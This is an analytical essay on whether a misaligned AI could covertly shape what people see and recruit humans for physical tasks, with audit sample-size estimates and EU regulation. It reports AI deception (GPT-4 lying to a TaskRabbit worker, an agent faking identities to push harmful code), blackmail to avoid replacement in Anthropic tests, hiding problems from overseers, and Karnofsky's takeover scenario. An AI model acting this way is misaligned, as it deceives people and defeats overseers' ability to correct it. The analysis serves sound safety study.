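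Users sometimes notice when an assistant leaves things out. In February 2025, people using Grok 3 found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. It appeared in the reasoning that the model displayed before its answers. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. Users could find the bias because it came from an instruction in plain English, which would not have existed if training had produced the same bias.

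*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites an experiment in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions without being told which tactics to use. The paper itself tests whether an interface that discloses a chatbot's manipulative tactics reduces the shift in users' beliefs. Such an interface might flag flattery or false urgency, but a true answer that leaves out the most important fact would be harder to flag.

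People may also notice the influence and go along with it anyway. In the e-book experiment, labels and warnings made no significant difference, while telling the model to hide its aim cut its effect by about half.

### What outsiders can measure

Researchers who suspect a feed of changing people can compare its users with similar people who don't use it. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people they need in each group:

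$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

Here *d* is the difference they hope to detect, in standard deviations. A study with this many people has about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed.

| Effect on the feed's users | Size (s.d.) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| One user in ten switches candidate | 0.2 | 400 |
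| Policy opinions shift as much as on X | 0.12 | about 1,100 |
| One user in a hundred switches candidate | 0.02 | 40,000 |
| Turnout rises as much as in Facebook's 2010 experiment | 0.008 | 250,000 |

Reliable control would be harder to keep secret than a slight influence. To be nearly sure of winning an evenly matched election, a large platform would have to change the votes of about one in ten users. Researchers could detect that with a hundredth as many people as they would need to detect a change of one in a hundred. Measuring people's opinions before the experiment as well as after can further reduce the number of people needed, which probably helps explain how the study of X detected a shift of 0.12 standard deviations with about 1,200 people in total.

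To detect this kind of influence, researchers need a comparison group that the system hasn't influenced. If nearly everyone used the same assistant, researchers would have to pay people to give it up, and those people would still talk to friends who used it.

A system could also concentrate on a few people. Suppose it moves 1% of users by half a standard deviation and leaves the others alone. The average shift across all users is only 0.005 standard deviations. Researchers would need 640,000 people in each group to detect that, but only 64 in each group if they knew which users to study.

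Measuring what a feed shows is usually easier than measuring how it affects people. Suppose posts critical of some company make up 10% of a neutral feed and 8% of a biased one. A little over 3,000 posts from each feed would be enough to detect the difference, if the posts were independent of each other. A few dozen test accounts could collect that many in a day. Real audits need more posts, because the same popular posts appear in many feeds. Auditors also have to know what to count. They wouldn't think to count stories about a hospital, for example, unless they already had some reason to suspect it.

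Software might also treat test accounts differently from real users. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. Researchers discovered the difference in emissions by measuring exhaust on the road. Researchers can similarly check a feed by asking real users to install a browser extension that records what they see, as Piccardi's and Gauthier's teams did.

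The company's own records would be better still, but Carroll and colleagues note that platforms rarely share them for research that might embarrass the company. Twitter published parts of its ranking code in 2023 without the weights, the learned numbers that determine how its models score posts. It also ended free access to its data that year, which many researchers had relied on. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking which posts were spreading.

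Leaks sometimes reveal how a platform has changed what people see. In February 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter's engineers had multiplied the score of Elon Musk's posts by 1,000 after he complained about their reach. Users noticed immediately, because his posts were all over their feeds, and people inside the company told Platformer how it had happened. If the engineers had raised the score by 5%, probably nobody outside would have noticed, and employees might not have thought it worth mentioning.

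Large campaigns also leave more traces. In November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a fringe candidate, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election after his videos spread on TikTok. Within two weeks, the government had released intelligence documents describing a network of about 25,000 accounts that promoted him, and the constitutional court had annulled the vote. People still dispute who ran the campaign and how many votes it moved. But someone had to create or hire those accounts, pay influencers and coordinate the posts, and each step left evidence, whereas a small change to a ranking algorithm requires none of these steps.

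If a misaligned model had a bias that no employee knew about, nobody could leak it. However, researchers can question a model in ways they can't question an editor, for instance by asking the same thing a thousand times and changing only a politician's name. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only use the model from outside, failed. The result is encouraging for a company that checks its own models, though these teams knew there was something to find.

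### When the overseers are the audience

A misaligned system would most need to mislead the people who decide whether to keep running it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published a story in 2021 about how this could happen without a sudden rebellion. In the story, AI systems run more and more of the economy, and people judge them by measurements and reports. When people discover a problem that the reports missed, they add checks and train the systems to do better. But the training rewards systems for having no visible problems, so hiding a problem works as well as fixing it. Eventually the systems control nearly everything people use to find out how things are going.

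Later that year Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a simpler case in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. An AI operates a vault that guards a diamond, and the owners check on the diamond through a camera. If they reward the AI whenever the camera shows the diamond in place, it can earn the same reward by putting a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera.

People could ask the AI whether the diamond is still there, but they would have to train it to answer, and they could only reward answers that seemed right to them. The AI might learn to report what is in the vault, or it might just as well learn to report what a person watching the camera would believe. Both would earn the same reward during training whenever people could judge the answer correctly. Christiano and his co-authors considered many training methods and found a way that each might fail.

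This version of premise 4 requires much less persuasion than steering a country does. The AI only has to leave a few things out of its reports, without changing anybody's values or arguing for anything. But overseers have more power to check than ordinary users do. They can open the vault, and they can plant known faults to see whether the AI reports them.

Random checks are weak against rare omissions, though. Suppose an AI summarises 10,000 safety reports a month and misstates the 20 that matter most to it. If staff reread 200 of the originals, they have about a one-in-three chance of finding any of the 20. If they reread 1,000, the chance is 88%, but they might take the one or two they found for honest mistakes. They would do better to check the reports the AI would have most reason to misstate, such as those about itself.

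### The rules in late 2026

The European Union has the most detailed rules on manipulation by AI. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which covers "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must also appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Nobody has to prove that a human meant to deceive, so a company can't escape the ban by pointing out that its software has no intentions.

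The ban is still poorly suited to stopping an AI that quietly selects what people see. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission's guidelines also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm. A regulator could rarely show that leaving out a story changed how a particular person voted. Showing that it changed the votes of one user in a hundred might require a study of 80,000 people.

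The guidelines also leave a lot outside the ban. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* gives the examples of a music service that avoids depressing songs and even subliminal techniques that encourage people to stop smoking, which are left out because they are unlikely to cause significant harm. Advertising that AI personalises to people's preferences isn't inherently manipulative. The ranking that favours posts about vaccines would presumably be legal too, even if the platform kept it secret.

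The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it did not apply until 2 August 2026. In a 2026 report, the European Commission said member states were still choosing the authorities responsible.

Since August the Commission has also had powers over companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order changes, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Access to the model is probably the most useful power against a hidden bias, because investigators could look for one before it had done any provable harm. In Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, a Commission official says its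 AI Office wants a "constructive dialogue" with companies, which suggests it won't begin with raids and fines.

Developers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale risks, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists "harmful manipulation" as one of them. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. The code describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, and mentions influence that people can't reasonably detect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

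Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own safety framework in September 2025. The framework sets a threshold for models that somebody could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI, by contrast, had removed persuasion that April from the dangerous capabilities that its Preparedness Framework tracks. It said it would address persuasion through its usage rules, which restrict political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. It still has to consider manipulation under the European code, which it signed a few months later.

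DeepMind's threshold mostly concerns how strongly a model can influence people when someone uses it for that purpose. A test of this kind would detect an unusually persuasive model, but could easily miss one that argues no better than average and consistently leaves out one side's best evidence. OpenAI's usage rules have a different gap, because they cover what customers do with a model and not a bias the model acquired in training.

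The EU's Digital Services Act may be more useful because it doesn't depend on proof of manipulation. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer a feed that doesn't use profiling, assess how their services might affect elections, and pay for an independent audit every year. They must also let researchers study their public data, and since October 2025 approved researchers have been able to request unpublished data.

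A feed without profiling gives users something to compare with the ranked feed, though it won't undo the follows that an algorithm has already prompted. If the hospital story appears in the plain feed and never in the ranked one, a user has some evidence that the ranking held it back. This works only if the plain feed is easy to use. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to make the option easier to find on Facebook and Instagram, and to stop switching people back to the ranked feed.

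Access to data would help researchers most in finding a small bias, because they could examine what millions of people saw without recruiting them. That access has been hard to get. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, and X challenged the fine in court. In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation of X to the new recommender system based on Grok. The law applies to platforms and search engines, so it is less clear how far researchers could use it to study an assistant's private conversations. Enforcement can also take longer than most election campaigns. The Commission opened the case that led to the fine in December 2023, two years before it punished X for failings that researchers had complained about publicly.

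## How a system without a body could get physical things done

An AI whose influence escaped every regulator would still need people to do things for it, because an information-only system can't carry a box or guard a door. Premise 5 is that people would do these things. This is true in a weak sense, since people act on emails from strangers every day. It is less clear how much they would do for an AI, how long they would keep doing it, and what would happen when one of them refused.

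### Seven ways to get someone to act

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* lists paying, blackmailing, tricking and asking people as ways an AI could get physical things done. An AI could also employ people, win their loyalty or advise someone who already has power. People use all seven methods on each other when they can't be present in person.

| Method | A human parallel | What usually makes it fail |
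|---|---|---|
| Paying | A landlord abroad hires a plumber he never meets | The money runs out, or the job looks suspicious |
| Asking | A charity emails its members for volunteers | The favour is too big |
| Employing | An owner runs her shop by phone | Nobody backs up her orders |
| Inspiring loyalty | A radio preacher collects donations | He asks for too much, or listeners lose interest |
| Deceiving | A fraudster phones a pensioner and claims to be her bank | She rings the bank |
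| Threatening | A gang leader sends orders from prison | Nobody outside will carry out the threat |
| Advising | A president's wife decides which papers he reads | He asks someone else |

The supplement also compares AI with crime bosses who ran their operations from prison. This seems a good comparison because a prisoner has little to work with except messages. Leaders of the Mexican Mafia, a Californian prison gang, have long collected money from drug dealers outside. The political economist David Skarbek explains that the dealers pay because they expect to go to prison, where the gang's members could hurt or protect them. The leaders' messages work because some recipients are willing to use violence. An AI could send similar messages, but it would first have to find people willing to use violence for it.

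### Paying and employing people

The best-known case of an AI hiring someone comes from tests of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. ARC Evals, the group that ran the test, describes it in *The TaskRabbit example*. The researchers told GPT-4 to hire someone to open an account with a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep software out. They gave it a login for TaskRabbit, a site for hiring odd-job workers, along with a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 couldn't use a browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it. The popular version of the story, in which the model decided to hire a man and lied to him about its eyesight, leaves out this help.

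The worker opened the account, but GPT-4 faced another CAPTCHA when it tried to log in. It planned to pass the puzzle to a copy of itself, but the researcher replaced that step with a hint that the worker could solve it. The worker asked, half joking, whether he was dealing with a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its notes that it should not reveal that it was a robot, and told him that it had a vision impairment. He sent the answers and got a five-star review and a tip, but by then the puzzle had expired.

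GPT-4 chose its messages to get the man to act, so in that sense it intended the effect. But hiring him was the researchers' idea. Only the lie seems to have been the model's own idea, since the published transcript contains no instruction to deceive him.

Three years later, an AI system can hire people without a researcher to work the browser. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) hire people to inspect a shopfront or collect a parcel. Semafor reports that one agent helping to run a convention noticed the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. The agent presumably intended that delivery, though only as part of a job somebody had given it.

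By September 2026 the site displayed more than 800,000 profiles, but Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains* notes that this number doesn't measure how many people have earned anything. Futurism's *Boss Moves* describes a WIRED reporter who offered his services for $20 an hour, well below the default rate of $50, and heard nothing.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined all 303 public listings on the site on 20 February, about two weeks after it opened. Software had posted about a third of them, though a person may have been directing it. The median pay was $25. The listings had attracted 50,953 applications, but their posters had marked only 37 listings as completed, and 35 of those had no worker on record. The site may have improved since then.

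The applicants also couldn't tell who was hiring them. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every one that had used software. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that people hired this way might help with a crime without knowing it, because each would see only one task. That would make them easier to recruit and harder to blame. But JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) says the agents usually work for a company or a developer. The site's terms make that client responsible for what the agent does, so the police could at least look for the client.

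An AI has also managed employees. In 2026 Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how well AI can run businesses, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to open a shop in San Francisco and make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude, chose the stock, advertised jobs and interviewed about 20 people with its camera off. Fortune (2026) reports that it hired two full-time workers. It needed them to staff the shop because it couldn't do the work itself.

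In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee for the first time. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), the lab told Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended "parting ways", and the lab's human staff reviewed the decision and carried it out. In July, Luna had recorded "no issue" when another employee opened the shop 91 minutes late.

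The legal arrangements matter more here than Luna's indulgent management style. Andon Labs rents the shop, employs the workers and guarantees their pay. The staff would have no reason to obey Luna if the lab told them not to.

### Crowds and loyal users

On 31 October 2024 a crowd gathered on O'Connell Street in Dublin for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. The Irish Post (2024) puts the crowd in the thousands, while a photo caption in The Independent puts it in the hundreds. A website that used AI to produce articles had listed the parade. Euronews (2024) reports that search engine optimisation, which means writing pages so that search engines rank them highly, helped the listing spread to news sites and social media.

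The supplement to If Anyone Builds It presents this as a case of a language model drawing hundreds of people "without even trying". That may overstate the model's role. The website's owner said that AI had done only 10% or 20% of the work, and that a human writer had mistakenly reused details of an earlier event. He had an interest in playing down the AI's part, but nobody has shown that a model invented the parade. Either way, no system intended to gather a crowd. People came because they wanted to see a parade, and they left when the police announced that there wasn't one and asked them to go.

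In another of the supplement's examples, AI agents deliberately brought people together. In June 2025 the organisers of a project called AI Village told several agents to write a story and share it with a hundred people in person. The agents invited people to a park in San Francisco, and about two dozen came. The agents asked very little of them, and many probably came out of curiosity about an event that AI had planned.

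In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, then restored it for paying customers within days because users campaigned for its return. There is no evidence that GPT-4o intended to cause the campaign, and its training is enough to explain the flattery that made users attached to it.

If a model did want to avoid being shut down, a large group of loyal users would be useful. But GPT-4o's users kept it available for only about six more months. In February 2026 OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT again, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Some users protested again, but this time the company went ahead with the removal.

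Loyalty can also lead one person to do something extreme. Krook describes Jaswant Singh Chail, who in December 2021 told a companion chatbot that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot replied that this was "very wise" and assured him that he could do it. Police arrested him with a crossbow before he reached her, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he had gone. But Chail was mentally ill and already had the plan. The chatbot mostly agreed with whatever he said, and it would be an overstatement to say that it intended an assassination.

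### Deceiving, threatening and advising

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that an agent had tried to get harmful code into a real software project while working on a computer-security exercise (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). The agent invented several identities and used them to put pressure on the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused to approve the code.

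Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It chose the messages to get the code approved, so the effect was more clearly intended here than in any of the other cases. But its larger aim was to finish the exercise, and the institute can't say when, if ever, it treated the people as real. The institute had given it open access to the internet and switched off some of the usual safeguards. Agents took unauthorised actions like this in 10 of 122 runs. The investigators found no resulting harm, but warned that in several cases only an alert human had prevented it.

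So far, AI systems have made threats mainly in simulations. In tests that Anthropic published in June 2025, models from several companies played an office assistant with access to a firm's email. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the assistant and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him into changing his decision in 96% of runs. The executive was fictional, so we don't know how often a real one would give in. An executive who didn't mind the affair becoming known could still switch the assistant off.

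A system that advises someone powerful needs the fewest helpers, because that person's subordinates already follow orders. After the US president Woodrow Wilson had a severe stroke in October 1919, his wife Edith decided which papers and visitors reached him. By her own account, the only decisions she made about public affairs were what was important enough to show him and when. This content selection for one person lasted for much of the remaining year and a half of his presidency.

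AI already advises people in power. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and a French competitor for a second opinion. Nothing suggests that either tried to steer him, and he presumably has plenty of human advisers. Even an adviser with Edith Wilson's access is limited by what the ruler can achieve. President Wilson badly wanted the Senate to approve the Treaty of Versailles, but senators rejected it twice while she was managing his papers.

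### Cats, emus and people who refuse

In *Superintelligence*, a 2016 talk published on Idle Words, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski argued that being clever doesn't make others obey. In his example, Stephen Hawking could study his cat's behaviour for years and still fail to talk it into a carrier. Cegłowski picked Hawking because he was disabled and, like an AI on a server, couldn't grab the cat. Einstein could have grabbed it, but the cat would have fought back, and knowing physics wouldn't have helped him. So an AI with a robot body might struggle too.

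His last example is Australia's war on emus. In 1932 the government sent soldiers with machine guns to kill emus that were ruining farmers' crops. The birds scattered into small groups that were hard to shoot, and the soldiers gave up.

The examples show that intelligence alone doesn't bring obedience. But people, unlike cats, can understand an offer of money or believe a lie about a bank account. Hawking also had to move one particular cat, while an AI could often ask thousands of people and use whoever agreed. If one person in a thousand would do an odd job without asking questions, an AI that messaged 10,000 people should find about ten of them. This works less well when the AI needs a particular person who has the authority to act, as the software maintainer did.

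The government also paid bounties for dead emus, and in 1934 hunters claimed about 57,000 in six months. Paying many people worked better than sending in the army, roughly as defenders of premise 5 would predict.

People can also do something that emus can't, which is compare notes and call the police. Suppose each helper has a 2% chance of becoming suspicious and reporting the plan. If they decide independently, the chance that none of *n* helpers reports it is

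$$0.98^{\,n}$$

If each helper independently has a 2% chance of reporting the plan, the chance that nobody reports it is 82% with ten helpers, 13% with a hundred and about 0.2% with three hundred. A plan that needs a few errands could easily go unreported, but one that needs hundreds of people would almost certainly be reported.

Helpers who see only a harmless piece of the plan have less to report, as Krook's argument suggests, and the police may ignore a strange story about a parcel. But keeping people ignorant also limits what they will do. Hardly anyone would guard a building against the police without knowing why, even if they might deliver a parcel for a stranger.

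The supplement to If Anyone Builds It suggests that a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. If so, it would be much less likely to be found out. But the danger would then come from the AI's scientific ability and have little to do with choosing what the public sees.

### Power, chips and repairs

An AI depends on people even when it isn't asking them for anything. Cegłowski points out that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, they would need centuries to start making microchips again. The knowledge and tools are spread across a whole civilisation. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced chips, and it relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

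The chips also break. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 of them in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Hardware faults caused most of them. Software restarted the training nearly every time, so people rarely had to restart it themselves. But software can't replace a burnt-out chip or repair a power line. If the people who do this work stopped, a data centre would gradually fail, and an operator could shut it down sooner by cutting the power.

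Holden Karnofsky, who writes about risks from AI, answers this objection in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post from 2022. He grants that the threat of being unplugged would make things harder for an AI, but doesn't find this very comforting. He starts from the number of AIs there could be. He assumes that training the first AI that matches a human remote worker would take 10<sup>30</sup> calculations, and that running a copy would take 10<sup>14</sup> a second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for a total of

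$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

The available computing power would be enough to run about 300 million copies of the AI for a year each. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine the same number of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. Most of us would be worried, even though those people had no bodies on Earth.

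In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs earn money and recruit human allies, who rent servers and buy property in their own names. Since the property officially belongs to people, the authorities have little reason to look at it. The AIs can then run there, safe from shutdown, while they develop weapons and build robots. Karnofsky says he means that they could kill, enslave or imprison everyone, not that they would subtly manipulate us.

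His comparison misses an important difference, which is that people on another planet would have their own power stations, while the AIs would be using ours. But the workers who keep a rented server running don't need to be loyal to an AI. A technician replaces a broken part because a customer has paid for it, and may never ask what the machine does. So depending on people is a weakness only if someone realises what is happening and can find the right machines, which makes secrecy important again.

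Karnofsky also assumes that AIs around the world would co-operate against people. If some AIs helped the investigators instead, the hidden servers would be much easier to find. In his scenario, the AIs use human helpers mainly to get robots and weapons, so it supports premise 5 only for the early stages of a takeover.

### The comparison with dictators

Another reply to the no-hands objection is that a dictator also relies on other people to arrest his opponents and collect taxes. He gives the orders and they carry them out, so perhaps an AI could do the same.

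This is partly right. As with Hume's sultan, an officer obeys a dictator largely because he expects other officers to obey and to arrest him if he refuses. The same arrangement could in principle work if a machine gave the orders.

An AI would have difficulty getting people to start obeying it. Dictators usually take over an army, a party or a government in which people already follow orders. A soldier who got an order from an unknown AI would have no reason to think his colleagues would punish him for ignoring it. Luna's staff had to take its decisions seriously only because Andon Labs would enforce them, and the lab could enforce them because courts and police enforce contracts. An AI could get the same kind of backing if a company or government formally put it in charge, or if it gave orders in a general's name and nobody checked.

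The people who carry out a dictator's orders are also the greatest danger to him. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and insiders removed about two thirds of them. An AI would have some advantages over a dictator, because it could talk to every officer at once, read their messages if it had access, and survive an assassination if copies of it were running elsewhere. But the engineers who run its computers would also be insiders, and they could remove it without violence.

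Holding power for years requires much more than getting tasks done. A courier has to agree to only one job, but a ruler needs thousands of people to keep obeying, even when the orders hurt them and a rival offers something better. The ruler also has to replace people who quit and punish those who rebel.

The evidence covers only the easier of these two things. AI systems have got people to solve a puzzle, deliver beer and come to a park, but people had assigned the AI systems most of these tasks. In the longest example, Luna managed a shop for a few months, with a human company backing it throughout. No known AI has kept people working for it against the wishes of its owners or the law. This is weak evidence about much more capable systems, which might be better at choosing helpers and keeping them.

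### Robots and networked machines

An AI may not need human helpers forever, because robots could eventually do the work. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It says companies might put their AIs in charge of fleets of robots, and that the longer AI takes to become very capable, the more robots there will be to take over. Many cars, locks, factories and military drones already respond to commands sent over a network, so an AI that broke into them could move things without persuading anyone.

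Robots are still unreliable workers. NDTV's *Two Humanoid Robots Fail 24-Hour Convenience Store Shift Challenge* (2026) describes a day in which six humanoid robots from the Chinese company Agibot staffed a shop in Shanghai. They completed 1,730 tasks, including making 147 coffees, but the two that cleaned and checked the shelves couldn't keep up. The cleaning robot came to a full rubbish bin, left its route, wandered out of the shop and didn't find its way back. Stash Pomichter, whose start-up hires people to walk its robot dogs around San Francisco, says AI agents are "still very bad at controlling hardware".

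Companies that sell AI assistants pass jobs to human workers when the software can't do them reliably, according to Vesti.bg's *Зад вашия AI агент все пак може да стои човек*, a Bulgarian report on CNBC's coverage. These jobs include phoning to book appointments and solving CAPTCHAs like the ones that stopped GPT-4. This means software can increasingly send a request for physical work to someone who is already waiting for it, but the companies arrange and pay for the work, so it doesn't show that an AI could recruit people against its owner's wishes.

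Better robots would replace couriers and shop assistants long before they replaced all human workers. Robots need charging, spare parts and repairs, and the factories that make them rely on miners, drivers and electricians. An AI with a thousand robots could guard a building, but it would still depend on people to supply the electricity.
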